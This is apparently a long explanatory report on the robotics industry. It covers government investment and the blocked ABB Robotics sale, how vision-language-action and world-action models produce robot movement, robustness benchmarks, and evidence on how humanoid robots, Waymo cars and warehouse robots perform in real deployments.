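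A separation has worked in an earlier deal. The Chinese appliance maker Midea bought most of the German robot maker Kuka in 2016 and early 2017, in a takeover that valued Kuka at about €4.5 billion. Kuka sold its US aerospace business to help win American approval, and the takeover went through. But that business was a small part of Kuka, so the precedent is only moderately encouraging for SoftBank.

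### Why governments treat robots as strategic assets

The Kuka takeover alarmed German politicians, and in 2017 Germany tightened its rules on foreign purchases of companies. China had already made robotics one of ten priority industries in its *Made in China 2025* plan of 2015. In September 2025 the US Commerce Department opened an investigation into whether imports of robots and industrial machinery threaten national security. All three governments evidently consider robots important despite the industry's small size. ABB Robotics' price of $5.375 billion is less than half of what Prometheus raised in one round.

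One reason is that robots are used to make many other products. A country that cannot obtain robots, spare parts or software support may struggle to expand its production of cars, electronics or weapons. Dependence on a supplier can last for decades, because a factory that has written its programs and trained its staff for one make of robot cannot easily switch to another.

Connected robots also raise security concerns. A supplier that maintains them remotely may learn what a factory makes and how quickly, and may be able to change the software or withdraw support. Governments worry about this access even when the supplier has never misused it, because the company could change owners or come under pressure from a foreign state. Ageing populations give governments another reason to invest in robotics, particularly in China and Japan, where governments hope machines will replace some retiring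 workers.

AI probably strengthens these concerns. A robot that learns on the job produces data that could improve thousands of other robots. The robot maker's owner is well placed to collect that data if customers agree to share it.

It is unclear which of these reasons motivated the Chinese authorities. SoftBank and ABB have passed on no explanation, and China also gave none in April 2026, when it blocked a foreign purchase of Manus, an AI start-up that had announced it was joining Meta. In October 2026 two Chinese ministries proposed changes to the country's list of export-restricted technologies. The proposal covers 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI. The commerce ministry called the revision routine, but together with the two blocked deals it suggests that China wants to keep AI and automation businesses out of foreign hands. China may also have blocked the ABB deal to gain bargaining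 power in other disputes.

### State funds and public programmes

Robot companies will receive only part of the money from China's largest announced fund, which also covers AI, quantum technology, hydrogen and other fields. China's planning agency announced this national venture guidance fund in March 2025 and expected it to attract about 1 trillion yuan over 20 years, nearly $150 billion at mid-2026 exchange rates. A guidance fund puts state money into smaller funds, which raise more from local governments and private investors and then buy shares in companies. The central government is contributing 100 billion yuan, and the rest depends on other investors.

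Local funds are smaller but more specific. Beijing has a robotics fund of 10 billion yuan (about $1.5 billion), and Shenzhen has announced one of the same size for AI and robotics together. These figures are also fund sizes, and managers may take years to invest the money. When a fund buys shares in a start-up as part of a funding round, the purchase can appear in venture totals such as ITJuzi's, so adding the funds to those totals would count some of the money twice.

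Chinese local governments also pay for training data. A state-backed centre opened in Shanghai in January 2025 with about 100 humanoid robots from several makers. People there guide the robots through tasks and record the movements. Sharing the site spreads a cost that most start-ups could not afford alone, but data from one type of robot may not transfer well to another with different hands or joints.

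The United States relies more on military purchases and research agencies. In late 2025 the Defense Department set out a programme of about $1 billion to buy several hundred thousand small attack drones in stages. Such purchases give manufacturers revenue rather than the capital a fund would provide, and lead them to build the machines the armed forces want. In November 2025 President Trump ordered the Department of Energy to develop an AI platform for science, known as the Genesis Mission. The order includes a review of which federal laboratories could run robotic experiments directed by AI. This could give AI systems access to physical equipment even if the government buys no new robots.

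European support is spread across research grants, loans and national programmes. Under a partnership on AI, data and robotics between the European Commission and industry and research associations, the EU plans to contribute up to €1.3 billion from 2021 to 2030, with a similar amount from the private side. The EU's contribution averages up to about €130 million a year, divided among the three fields. Tesla's capital spending in the third quarter of 2026 was several times the EU's planned contribution for the whole decade. The European Investment Bank, which is owned by the EU's member states, also took part in Neura's funding round.

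China has the largest announced public funds, but the totals combine several technologies and long periods, and nobody publishes a full account of how much has reached robot makers. The evidence therefore doesn't show that China's governments have spent more on robots than American companies have. The clearest difference is that Chinese officials often invest in companies directly, while most of the capital in the United States comes from private investors and the profits of large firms.

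### The stock market

A stock-market listing lets a robot company raise money by selling new shares to more investors. It also lets early backers sell their existing shares, though those sales bring no money into the company. Venture funds will pay more for a start-up if they expect to be able to sell later, so the prospect of a listing affects the venture figures.

UBTech, a Shenzhen maker of humanoid robots, listed in Hong Kong in December 2023. Unitree, a Chinese maker of four-legged and humanoid robots, applied in March 2026 to list on the STAR Market, the Shanghai Stock Exchange's board for technology companies. It proposed to raise about 4.2 billion yuan (roughly $600 million) and spend nearly half of that on AI models for its robots.

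Listed companies must publish audited accounts, so investors can check sales and losses that a private start-up may keep secret. The accounts are less helpful when robots are a small part of a larger business. XPeng, a Chinese electric-car maker listed in New York and Hong Kong, is developing a humanoid called Iron, and Tesla is developing one called Optimus, but anyone who buys shares in either company for its humanoid is investing mostly in a car maker.

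## How a robot foundation model turns an instruction into movement

Unitree plans to spend nearly half the proceeds of its share sale on AI models for its robots, and Tesla wants to use its first Optimus robots mainly to record training data. Most robot foundation models are vision-language-action (VLA) models. A newer family, world-action models, predicts what the robot's cameras will show next as well as how to move. The best models of both kinds can now do some household tasks in rooms that were not in their training data, but their success rate often falls sharply when the camera angle, the objects or the task changes.

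### From a sentence to a moving arm

Suppose someone tells a two-armed kitchen robot to put the cup in the sink. The robot's computer collects the latest camera images, the text of the instruction, and the current angle of every joint.

The first part of the model, its backbone, is a vision-language model, the kind of network that lets a chatbot answer questions about a photo. Its developer has already trained it on images and text from the web. The backbone cuts each image into small patches and the instruction into pieces of words, turns each piece into a list of numbers, and mixes those lists over many rounds. By the end, the numbers for the patches that show the cup also reflect the instruction's mention of a cup, without any engineer having written a cup detector or a rule about sinks.

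The second part, the action module, is a smaller network that uses the backbone's internal numbers and the joint angles to produce an action chunk, a short sequence of future movements. Each action specifies a target for every joint (or a position and tilt for each hand) and how wide to open each gripper. A robot with two six-jointed arms and two grippers needs 14 numbers per action, so a chunk of 50 actions contains 700 numbers.

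Ordinary feedback loops in the joints then drive the motors towards each target in turn, as they do in an arm that follows a fixed program. The VLA model usually doesn't set motor currents directly. After the robot has carried out some or all of the chunk, it takes new images and the model produces a new chunk, so the hand can adjust if the cup slips.

Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, a survey of 89 works, write the whole mapping as

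$$\pi(A_t \mid I_t, \ell_t, q_t), \qquad A_t = [a_t, a_{t+1}, \dots, a_{t+H-1}]$$

Here $I_t$ stands for the images at time $t$, $\ell_t$ for the instruction and $q_t$ for the joint positions. The policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each possible chunk $A_t$ of $H$ actions, the first of which is $a_t$.

Most VLA models use only the current images. A robot with such a model can't detect whether it has already rinsed a cup unless the cup looks different afterwards. Adding past images requires more computing, and the network may learn to rely on patterns in the history that have nothing to do with the right action.

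The backbone is usually much larger than the action module. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a model from the American company Physical Intelligence that has about 4 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) in its backbone and 860 million in its action module.

### Actions as tokens

The first VLA model, Google's RT-2 of 2023, treated movement as a kind of text. A language model writes by choosing tokens, usually words or parts of words, one at a time from a fixed vocabulary. RT-2 divided the range of each movement into 256 steps and gave each step a token. If the range for sideways movement is −5 to +5 centimetres, each step is about 0.4 millimetres wide, and a move of 2 centimetres to the left becomes roughly the 77th token. Ordinary software turns the tokens back into distances.

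This let Google reuse a vision-language model almost unchanged, and knowledge from the web carried over to the robot's behaviour. But producing tokens one by one is slow, and the two-armed kitchen robot would need 700 of them for each chunk. The largest version of RT-2, with 55 billion parameters, ran on computers in a data centre and chose only one to three actions a second.

A later method, FAST, compresses a chunk into fewer tokens with the discrete cosine transform, which JPEG images also use, and makes training up to five times faster. Physical Intelligence still uses these tokens to train the backbone of π0.7, which learns by predicting them, while the action module learns a different method for producing the robot's movements. Ai and colleagues also stop the action module's errors from changing the backbone, because an untrained module can damage what the backbone has already learned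 about pictures and words.

### Flow matching

The other method, flow matching, is now the usual choice in leading models. It produces all the numbers in a chunk together, starting with random values and correcting them in a few steps.

In training, a demonstration supplies a true action chunk $A$, such as the 700 numbers recorded while a person guided the robot's arms. The computer also draws $\varepsilon$, a list of 700 random numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and a mixing level $\tau$ between 0 and 1. It blends the two:

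$$A^{\tau} = \tau A + (1-\tau)\,\varepsilon$$

At $\tau = 0$ the blend is pure noise, and at $\tau = 1$ it is the demonstrated movement. As $\tau$ rises, the blend travels in a straight line from one to the other. Its velocity is the derivative with respect to $\tau$, which is $A - \varepsilon$. The network's task is to predict this velocity from the blend, the value of $\tau$ and the observation $o$ (the images, instruction and joint positions). Training adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ to reduce the average squared error

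$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\,\big\| v_\theta(A^{\tau}, \tau, o) - (A - \varepsilon) \big\|^2$$

where $v_\theta$ is the network's prediction and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over demonstrations, random draws and values of $\tau$.

When the robot is working there is no true chunk to copy. The computer draws fresh noise, sets $\tau$ to 0, and repeatedly moves the numbers a little way in the direction that the network predicts:

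$$A^{\tau+\Delta\tau} = A^{\tau} + \Delta\tau \, v_\theta(A^{\tau}, \tau, o)$$

*Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) describes a VLA model from the Chinese electronics maker Xiaomi that uses five steps with $\Delta\tau = 0.2$. If every relevant demonstration has the value 10 for a particular number in the chunk, and the noise for that number starts at −2, the velocity is 12. Each step then adds 2.4, so the number goes from −2 to 0.4, 2.8, 5.2, 7.6 and finally 10. The large backbone runs once per chunk, and only the smaller action module runs five times.

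The main reason for this indirect procedure is that demonstrations differ. Suppose a bottle stands in front of the cup, and half the operators went round it on the left (−10) and half on the right (+10). A network trained to give one answer with the least squared error would output the average, 0, and drive the hand into the bottle. Flow matching also learns an average, but only over the demonstrations that could have produced the current blend. When the blend is nearly pure noise, that average includes both routes, so the first step commits the hand to neither. Once the numbers shift toward +10, the right-hand demonstrations dominate the average, and the remaining steps lead to +10. Different starting noise can lead to the left-hand route, so a robot may act differently on two attempts at the same task.

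Some researchers count $\tau$ in the opposite direction. *W2A* (Zhang, Mu and colleagues, 2026) sets $\tau = 1$ for pure noise, which reverses the sign of the target and the direction of the steps, but the method is otherwise the same.

### Timing

Fifty actions at 50 per second last one second. If the computer needs 0.1 seconds to produce the next chunk, the robot gets through

$$0.1 \times 50 = 5 \text{ actions}$$

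before the new plan arrives. That is close to real figures. Physical Intelligence's π0 takes 73 milliseconds per chunk on a desktop graphics card, or about four actions, and 86 milliseconds when the computer sends the chunk to the robot over Wi-Fi.

The simplest way to deal with the delay is to stop the robot while the computer works, but then the arm pauses at the end of every chunk. The robot can instead keep following the old plan until the new one is ready. But if the old plan goes round the bottle on the left and the new one goes round on the right, the arm jerks as it switches. A method called real-time chunking avoids this by fixing the first five actions of the new chunk to the ones the robot will carry out anyway, and generating the other 45 to follow on smoothly. It works with existing flow-matching models without further training.

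Developers also choose how much of each chunk to use. Zhang and colleagues' robot carries out only the first part, then plans again from new images. A robot that takes a new image every half second and needs 0.1 seconds to plan can take up to 0.6 seconds to respond when someone moves the cup. In that time, a hand moving at half a metre per second travels 30 centimetres. The joint controllers run far faster, but they only hold the arm to its planned path and have no information about the cup. The same delay can occur when a person's hand is in the way, so a robot near people needs a separate, faster way to stop.

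### Slow planners and fast controllers

A large neural network gives better answers but takes longer, so many developers run the large and small parts of a robot's model at different speeds. In GR00T N1, a humanoid model from the chip company Nvidia, the vision-language part runs 10 times a second and the robot receives 120 actions a second. Google's Gemini Robotics keeps its backbone in a data centre and a small action decoder on the robot, so the robot depends on its network connection. The whole loop takes about a quarter of a second, but the robot still gets 50 actions a second because the decoder outputs several actions at a time.

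In another arrangement, a planner instructs a controller in ordinary sentences. Given "clean up the kitchen", the planner writes "pick up the cup", waits for the controller to do it, and then writes "put the cup in the sink". A person can read and correct these subtasks. Ai and colleagues had people coach a robot through loading a sweet potato into an air fryer, one spoken step at a time. They then trained a planner on the coaching, and the robot did the task without a coach.

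Verbal instructions leave out details, such as how to hold a fridge handle. To supply them, π0.7 can use a model that generates images of what each camera should show a few moments later. The controller then moves the robot to make the camera views match those images.

A planner can also choose the wrong subtask, which a skilled controller will then carry out well. *τ0-VLA* (Cai, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tries to catch such mistakes before the robot moves. When the planner is uncertain, it proposes several subtasks. One network generates an image of the likely result of each, and another scores how far that result advances the whole task. The system keeps the best candidates, repeats the process for subtasks that could follow them, and then chooses the next subtask. If it makes three proposals per candidate, keeps the best two and looks two steps ahead, one decision requires nine generated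 images (three for the first step and six for the second). The extra computation improved both the choice of subtasks and the success of real robots on jobs lasting up to 12 minutes, such as making tea and tidying a room. The method is less suited to sudden events, since the robot may have to react before the search ends.

### Where the training data comes from

Because the web has hardly any records of robot movement, developers combine several sources.

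Teleoperation gives the most direct data, because the images, joint positions and commands come from a real robot doing the task. But every hour of data takes an hour of robot and operator time, and most of the data comes from a few kinds of rooms and tasks.

Hand-held grippers are cheaper. A person does the task using a gripper fitted with a camera, with no robot present. Xiaomi collected more than 100,000 hours of recordings this way in homes, shops, factories and offices, the equivalent of about 50 people working full time for a year. It then used a vision-language model to describe what changed in each short segment, which took about two weeks for the whole collection. A second stage of training used about 10,000 hours of recordings, mostly from real robots, to adapt the robot model to robot arms and to commands such as "pick up the shoes".

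First-person video of people at work is more plentiful still, but it doesn't record hand positions or forces. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Foundation to Application*, estimate the camera's path and the pose of the hands from the video, and use the results as if they were robot movements. Much raw data is unusable. For their model, LingBot-VLA 2.0, they kept 50,000 of about 90,000 hours of robot data and 10,000 of about 20,000 hours of video. They discarded recordings in which the movement was jerky, the robot barely moved, or the recorded joint positions did not match the video.

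Simulation can produce millions of attempts without wearing out a motor, though cloth, liquids and friction behave differently in simulation than in the real world. Nvidia used 780,000 simulated episodes to train GR00T N1.

Robots can also learn from their own practice, including failures. Ai and colleagues label each recording with its speed, a quality score from 1 to 5, and any mistakes. When the robot is working, they ask the network for a fast attempt of quality 5 without mistakes. The labels let the network learn from a recording of a mistake, such as dropping a cup, without learning to repeat it. An earlier Physical Intelligence method, RECAP, trains on how much better or worse than expected each action turned out. On the hardest tasks, including folding laundry and making espresso, it more than doubled the work done per hour and roughly halved the failure rate.

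Most developers mix in web data so that the backbone keeps its general knowledge. *Xiaomi-Robotics-0* (2026), on Xiaomi's previous model, lists more than 80 million image-and-text samples alongside the robot recordings. The size of the benefit is less clear. In tests of π0.5, an earlier Physical Intelligence model, web data helped with objects missing from the robot data but had no statistically significant effect on overall success.

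The largest totals come from the American company Generalist AI. Its *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* reports 270,000 hours of real-world manipulation data, and according to The Robot Report, the company trained GEN-0's successor, GEN-1, on half a million hours.

| Model | Training data | Main source |
|---|---|---|
| π0 (2024) | about 10,000 hours | teleoperated robots |
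| τ0-VLA (2026) | 40,115 hours | mixed real-world data |
| LingBot-VLA 2.0 (2026) | about 60,000 hours | robots, some human video |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 (2026) | over 100,000 hours, then about 10,000 | hand-held grippers, then mostly robots |
| GEN-1 (2026) | about 500,000 hours | real-world data |

An hour of teleoperation on the robot that will do the job is probably more useful for training than an hour with a hand-held gripper, and a hundred hours of data are more useful when they come from a hundred homes than from one table.

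To test whether more data makes real robots perform better, Xiaomi trained versions of one model on different amounts of gripper data, up to about 20,000 hours, and then gave them all the same second stage of training on robot data. The robots had to put away shoes, pack a bag, organise a table and tidy a sofa, in rooms and with objects that were not in the training data.

| Gripper data | Success in unfamiliar rooms |
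|---|---|
| none | 26% |
| about 2,500 hours | 53% |
| about 10,000 hours | 69% |
| about 20,000 hours | 75% |

The design is good because only the amount of gripper data changed. The first 2,500 hours doubled the success rate, while going from 10,000 to 20,000 hours added six percentage points. With the full 20,000 hours, enlarging the network from 2.6 billion to 10.5 billion parameters raised the success rate from 61% to 79%. But all four tasks were in the second-stage training data, so the experiment measures how well the robot performs familiar tasks in new rooms. It provides little evidence about tasks that the robot has never practised.

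### Models that also predict what will happen

A VLA model learns from images with captions and from recorded actions, and neither directly teaches it what happens after a push. World-action models start instead from a network that generates video, and learn to predict future images and actions together:

$$p(O_{t+1:t+k},\, A_t \mid o_t, \ell_t)$$

$O_{t+1:t+k}$ stands for the next $k$ images (or a compressed form of them), $A_t$ for the action chunk, $o_t$ for the current observation and $\ell_t$ for the instruction. One such model, WorldVLA, trains on two kinds of example, according to *LIBERO-Plus* (2025). In one, the network predicts actions from images and an instruction. In the other, it predicts the next image from an image and an action. The hope is that a network that can predict a cup tipping over will also choose better ways to hold it.

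These models can learn from video that has no action labels. *ZimaBlue* (2026) tests this with real robots on tasks that were absent from the training data. A model trained only on about 300 hours of data from the robot being tested succeeded in 36.1% of attempts. Adding data from other robots, for about 6,000 hours in all, raised that to 46.1%. With a first stage of training on 60,000 hours of mostly first-person video, the success rate reached 66.9%, and with 120,000 hours it reached 77.8%. This is a harder test than Xiaomi's because the tasks themselves were new. The success rates in the two tests are not comparable because the robots and tasks differ.

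Predicting video takes a lot of computing. *Think Like a World Model, Act Like a VLA* (Dao, Yamsani and colleagues, 2026) reports that DreamZero, a world-action model with 14 billion parameters, needs three seconds per prediction on an H100, a data-centre chip. A robot that takes 50 actions a second would use up three chunks in that time. The same paper reports 65 milliseconds for π0.5 on a consumer graphics card. Kadam and Parsa report a much faster rate for DreamZero, about seven predictions a second after heavy optimisation. The gap probably reflects different hardware and settings.

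ZimaBlue gets around the delay by running a 5-billion-parameter video model slowly and a 0.5-billion-parameter action module quickly. The small module reuses the large one's internal numbers, and the control loop takes 33 milliseconds. Dao and colleagues train a small VLA model to match a video model's internal description of each scene, then discard the video model after training, so it adds no delay when the robot runs. On LIBERO, the most widely used set of simulated tasks for VLA models, average success rose from 95.3% to 97.9%. On a harder simulated test with a humanoid, it rose from 48.2% to 50.5%, but results there vary by about two points from run to run, so the second gain may be due to chance.

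It is still unclear whether world-action models handle unfamiliar conditions better than VLA models. *OpenWAM* (2026) compares the two on several sets of tasks and finds no substantial overall gap. World-action models did better under familiar conditions but worse under new ones, the opposite of what ZimaBlue might suggest. But ZimaBlue mainly compares versions of one world-action model trained on different amounts of data. It shows that video helps such a model a great deal, but not whether a VLA model with equally broad data would do as well. *OpenWAM* also concludes that enough varied data can make up for the weakness of either kind of model. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) finds that world-action models often disturb nearby objects less, which matters in a crowded kitchen, though the evidence comes only from simulation and does not establish the cause.

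The boundary between VLA models and world models is blurring, since π0.7 is a VLA model that uses predicted images. *What Matters for World Modeling in Vision-Language-Action Models?* (2026) found that adding future prediction to VLA models improved performance on long simulated tasks under changed conditions by 1.3 to 3.7%.

### What happens when the scene or the task changes

Many VLA models now score above 95% on LIBERO, a benchmark in which a simulated arm moves household objects. Those scores are a poor guide to how well a robot will perform elsewhere. On LIBERO-PRO, a modified version, OpenVLA and π0 fell from above 90% to zero when testers moved the objects slightly from their training positions, apparently because the models had memorised where to reach.

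LIBERO-Plus changes one kind of test condition at a time. *Faster-WAM* (2026) collects results for several models, including two generations of models from Physical Intelligence and a world-action model, LingBot-VA.

| What changes | π0 | π0.5 | LingBot-VA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lighting | 85.0% | 96.9% | 82.3% |
| Background | 81.4% | 94.6% | 53.1% |
| Image noise | 79.0% | 89.7% | 64.4% |
| Objects | 68.9% | 85.7% | 76.2% |
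| Wording of the instruction | 58.8% | 85.6% | 86.4% |
| Camera position | 13.8% | 75.4% | 40.9% |
| Robot's starting position | 6.0% | 77.5% | 83.0% |

Changed lighting did little harm, but a moved camera or a different starting position made the older π0 almost useless. Its successor did far better on both, probably largely because its training covered more robots and homes. Weak points also differ between designs. A world-action model in *What Visual Representations Do World Action Models Need?* (2026) succeeded in 94.3% of attempts under changed lighting and 91.1% with reworded instructions, but only 51.2% from a new viewpoint.

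A high score on reworded instructions can be misleading, because a model can succeed without using the instruction if the scene suggests only one sensible task. Many models in the LIBERO-Plus tests largely ignored the instruction. *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) removes this shortcut in a small trial on a real robot. The same four objects stood in the same places for six tasks, so only the instruction showed which task to do. The original model made the same movement whatever the instruction and never succeeded. A modified version succeeded in 50% of attempts with the original wording and 40% with new wording. *APT* (2026) describes a related failure in real pick-and-place trials with unfamiliar objects, where π0.5 often confused objects of similar colour, mistaking an aubergine for a grape, for example. An attacker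 could exploit the same sensitivity to images and wording.

New tasks are harder still. *VLA-GAUGE* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 VLA models in simulation on 270 scenarios, with 50 attempts at each. Some scenarios were new examples of the kinds of task found in LIBERO, while others had objects, layouts, instructions or combinations of steps that LIBERO does not cover. The average success rate was 32.9% in the first group and 7.2% in the second. One model that had scored 99.1% on LIBERO scored 8.0% overall. On unfamiliar tasks that required several skills in sequence, nine of the 12 models never succeeded.

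Disturbances also do more harm when combined. Xiao and colleagues changed what the camera showed, where things stood and how accurately the arm moved, first separately and then together. The average robustness score fell from 16.5 with one type of change to 2.9 with all three. A real kitchen can easily differ from the training data in all three ways at once, so tests that change one thing at a time probably overstate how well the models would work there.

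Much of the weakness seems to come from narrow training data. Xiao and colleagues took scenarios on which all 12 models had failed completely, trained π0.5 on successful demonstrations from some of them, and tested it on others with different tasks and layouts. Its success rate rose by 72.4 percentage points. This is encouraging for developers who can find failures beforehand, but a robot in a home will meet cases that nobody tested. When robots doing paid work meet such cases, a person often has to step in.

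Newer models trained on more data do better on new tasks, but still do clearly worse on them than on familiar ones. In RoboCasa365, a large set of simulated kitchen tasks, Xiaomi-Robotics-1 succeeded in 80.2% of attempts at single skills and 57.1% at familiar combinations of skills. Its success rate on combinations not in its training was 32.1%, more than twice the best earlier result of 14.9%.

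## How well AI-controlled robots work outside the laboratory

Robots that run on learned software now do paid work, but their records vary widely. Waymo's driverless cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers on similar streets. Humanoid robots are selling quickly, mostly for entertainment, research and recording training data, while most of those in factories are still on trial. Few operators publish how often a person has to help a robot, so it is hard to tell from a success rate how well the robot works on its own.

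### Who buys humanoids

The market researcher Counterpoint counted more than 16,000 humanoid robots shipped worldwide in the third quarter of 2026 and more than 38,000 since January, according to ПРАЙМ's *Поставки гуманоидных роботов в мире в третьем квартале превысили 16 тысяч* (2026). This is consistent with its earlier count of just over 22,000 for the first half (Counterpoint Research, 2026). Counterpoint also published the percentage of first-half robots that went to each use, and the unit numbers below apply those percentages to 22,000.

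| Use, first half of 2026 | Share | Approximate units |
|---|---|---|
| Entertainment, data production and research | over 60% | over 13,000 |
| Service and guidance | 19% | 4,200 |
| Manufacturing | 13% | 2,900 |
| Warehousing and logistics | 5% | 1,100 |

Only about 4,000 of the 22,000 robots went to factories and warehouses. Many of the others perform at events in China, where companies rent them out, or record training data for later robots. The factory share seems to be growing. IDC (2026), another market researcher, found that performances, education, data collection and guided tours made up more than 85% of deployments in 2025.

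Growth in humanoid robot shipments in the third quarter of 2026 came mainly from shops, theme parks and public spaces, according to DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026). The Chinese maker AgiBot may have nearly 1,000 robots in Chimelong's amusement parks by the end of the year, the Russian news site Infox.ru reports, and Galbot's robots in pharmacies have moved from a pilot to regular operation. Counterpoint's Ethan Qi says factory and warehouse use is still mostly experimental and expects it to expand more noticeably in the first half of 2027.

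The makers' market shares support the same conclusion. UBTech shipped about 1,000 humanoids in the first half and about 3,200 in the third quarter, when it had 19.8% of the market. That increase accounts for more than half of the industry's growth over an average first-half quarter. Infox.ru attributes UBTech's rising sales to a new line of lifelike robots that interact with visitors, although the company also makes a factory robot. HumanoidMegaHub, an industry news site, describes total third-quarter shipments as "up 45%". That matches growth over the average first-half quarter, so it is probably not a yearly rate.

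Other counts for the first half differ widely. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) cites one count of 19,100 worldwide and another of more than 30,000 from Chinese makers alone. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (Koetsier, 2026) gives IDC's figure of nearly 25,000. The categories differ too. TechNode (2026), which reports the 19,100 count, puts "industrial and commercial" uses above 70%, which looks like the opposite of Counterpoint's finding. One count probably classifies a robot that a shopping centre rents for a dance show as "commercial" and the other as "entertainment".

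American makers have shipped few robots for the money they have raised. Fortune (2026) reports that the research firm Omdia counted more than 13,000 humanoid robots shipped in 2025. AgiBot and Unitree each shipped over 5,000, while Figure AI and Tesla each shipped a few hundred or fewer.

### Why 99% is often too low

Most useful jobs have many steps, and one failed step can spoil the whole job. If each of $n$ steps succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the job succeeds with probability

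$$P = p^n$$

At 99% per step, a 20-step job succeeds with probability $0.99^{20} \approx 0.82$, so nearly one attempt in five fails.

| Success per step | Success of a 20-step job |
|---|---|
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |
| 99.9% | 98% |
| 99.99% | 99.8% |

To complete 99% of such jobs, the robot can fail only about one step in 2,000.

Retrying helps a great deal if the robot detects its mistakes. If it detects every failed step and gets a second try with the same odds, a step fails both times only once in 10,000, and the job succeeds 99.8% of the time. If the robot misses one failure in ten, the job's success rate drops to about 98%. But a second try can't help once a glass has broken, and it often fails for the same reason as the first, such as a shiny wrapper that interferes with the camera.

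The number of failures also depends on how many tasks the robots do. A robot that does 1,000 tasks a day and succeeds at 99.9% of them fails once a day on average, and only about 37% of its days pass without a failure. That is a small nuisance with one robot, but a site with 500 of them would have 500 failures a day. If a person needs five minutes to fix each one, that is 42 hours of work, or about five eight-hour shifts. At a 99% success rate, it would be 5,000 failures and 52 shifts. The difference between 99% and 99.9% can therefore decide whether the robots save any labour. HumanoidMegaHub describes a pilot by Audi and the robot maker Agile Robots on a task that occurs a million times a day. Even at 99.9%, that would mean 1,000 failures daily.

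### Demonstrations, success rates and human help

A video can show that a robot can do a task, but not how often it succeeds. A robot that succeeds in 30% of attempts has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten takes. The company making the video also chooses the room, the objects and the lighting. *XPolicyLab* (2026) shows how much a fixed scene can raise a model's success rate, using a public ranking based on 50 simulated two-armed tasks. The top model succeeded in 77.8% of attempts under standard conditions, but in only 1.9% when the testers randomised the conditions. The success rate of Physical Intelligence's π0.5 fell much less, from 70.7% to 46.0%. On a harder set of 42 simulated tasks, the best model succeeded in under 15% of attempts.

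Success rates from real workplaces can also be hard to interpret. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026) reports that AgiBot's robots in a factory tell good products from faulty ones with a 100% success rate. How informative that figure is depends on the number of attempts. As a rule of thumb, if a robot has had no failures in $n$ attempts, its true failure rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, at 95% confidence. After 300 attempts without a failure, a failure rate of nearly 1% is still possible. Recognising a faulty product is also only part of the job, since the robot then has to pick it up and put it in the right place.

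Human help is harder to detect from outside. Suppose a robot sorts 1,000 parcels into the right bins, with a remote operator taking over for 50 of them. Its maker could report 100% success, or 95% if it counts only the parcels the robot handled alone. HumanoidMegaHub describes a humanoid from the Swiss start-up Embodied AI as "teleoperated from day one" and more than 98% reliable in factories. If operators steer it through the difficult cases, that figure measures the robot and its operators together.

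Public demonstrations can also make it unclear how much a robot does on its own. At a Tesla event in October 2024, Optimus robots served drinks and chatted with guests while Tesla staff remotely controlled much of what they did. The home-robot company 1X was more open about its use of remote control. When it began taking orders for its NEO humanoid in October 2025, it offered to have employees steer the robot through chores it had not yet learned.

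Using teleoperation this way is acceptable, but how much labor it saves depends on how many robots one person can oversee. If each robot needs its own operator, a person is still doing the work, only remotely. Waymo told a US senator in early 2026 that it had about 70 remote assistants on duty at a time for some 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43. They answer queries from the car's software, such as whether a lane is closed, while the car continues to drive itself.

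That ratio works only while the cars need help at different times. In December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's software treats a dead light as a four-way stop, but many cars also sent requests for human confirmation, which arrived faster than staff could answer. Cars blocked junctions, and Waymo suspended its service. The formula for independent failures would have badly underestimated the risk of so many cars needing help at once.

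### Warehouses and car plants

Amazon has about a million robots, according to *Amazon ma już milion robotów* (Łysoń, 2026). HumanoidMegaHub reports that Amazon has built a robot model with 62 billion parameters, about 13 times the size of π0.7, and already runs it on 500 robots. That is a substantial deployment for such a large model, but only about 0.05% of Amazon's fleet. The number of robots also doesn't measure how many items they handle or how often people step in.

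There is better evidence for a more specialised Amazon machine. In *Stow* (2025), Amazon engineers describe a robot that pushes items into crowded fabric shelves, which requires constant contact with soft, irregular things. It stowed more than 500,000 items in a working warehouse at about human speed. *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna* (Greenawalt, 2025) presented another Amazon robot, a system of several coordinated arms called Blue Jay, in October 2025. By the following February, Amazon had stopped using Blue Jay in operations, though it said it would keep using the underlying technology.

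Digit, a two-legged robot from the American company Agility Robotics, has one of the longest commercial records of any humanoid. Since June 2024 it has moved plastic containers in a warehouse near Atlanta for the logistics company GXO. Agility announced in November 2025 that Digit had moved more than 100,000 of them. That is roughly 280 per working day for all the robots combined. A person who moved one container a minute would move 480 in an eight-hour shift. Setup and testing probably took up some of those 17 months, so the average understates Digit's current speed, but the total is better evidence that the robots can stay in service for a long time than that they work quickly. HumanoidMegaHub reports that the farm-equipment maker AGCO plans to put Digit on the production floor of a Kansas factory in 2027.

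In November 2025, Figure AI published unusually detailed numbers on its humanoid robots at BMW's plant in South Carolina, where they put sheet-metal parts into a welding fixture. The robots loaded more than 90,000 parts in more than 1,250 hours, or about 72 an hour. The intended pace was three parts every 84 seconds, or about 129 an hour. The difference may be due to time spent waiting for the production line as well as slow or failed attempts.

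Figure aimed for its robot to place more than 99% of parts correctly and to need no human intervention during a shift. At 72 parts an hour, the robot handles 720 parts in a ten-hour shift, so a 1% error rate would mean about seven misplaced parts. The robot would have to correct these itself to meet the second target. Figure gave these targets without reporting how many interventions took place.

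Chinese makers have placed more humanoids in factories. AgiBot has groups of its G2 robots on lines that make consumer electronics and car parts, according to Counterpoint Research, and Galbot has tested its robots on the battery maker CATL's production lines. UBTech, which sells mainly to car and electronics manufacturers, raised its 2026 shipment forecast for its factory humanoid from 2,000–3,000 to 5,000. Yet UBTech's founder describes humanoids in Chinese factories as "only half as efficient as humans", according to MERICS, a German research institute that studies China. His statement goes against his company's interest, so it deserves more weight than most makers' figures.

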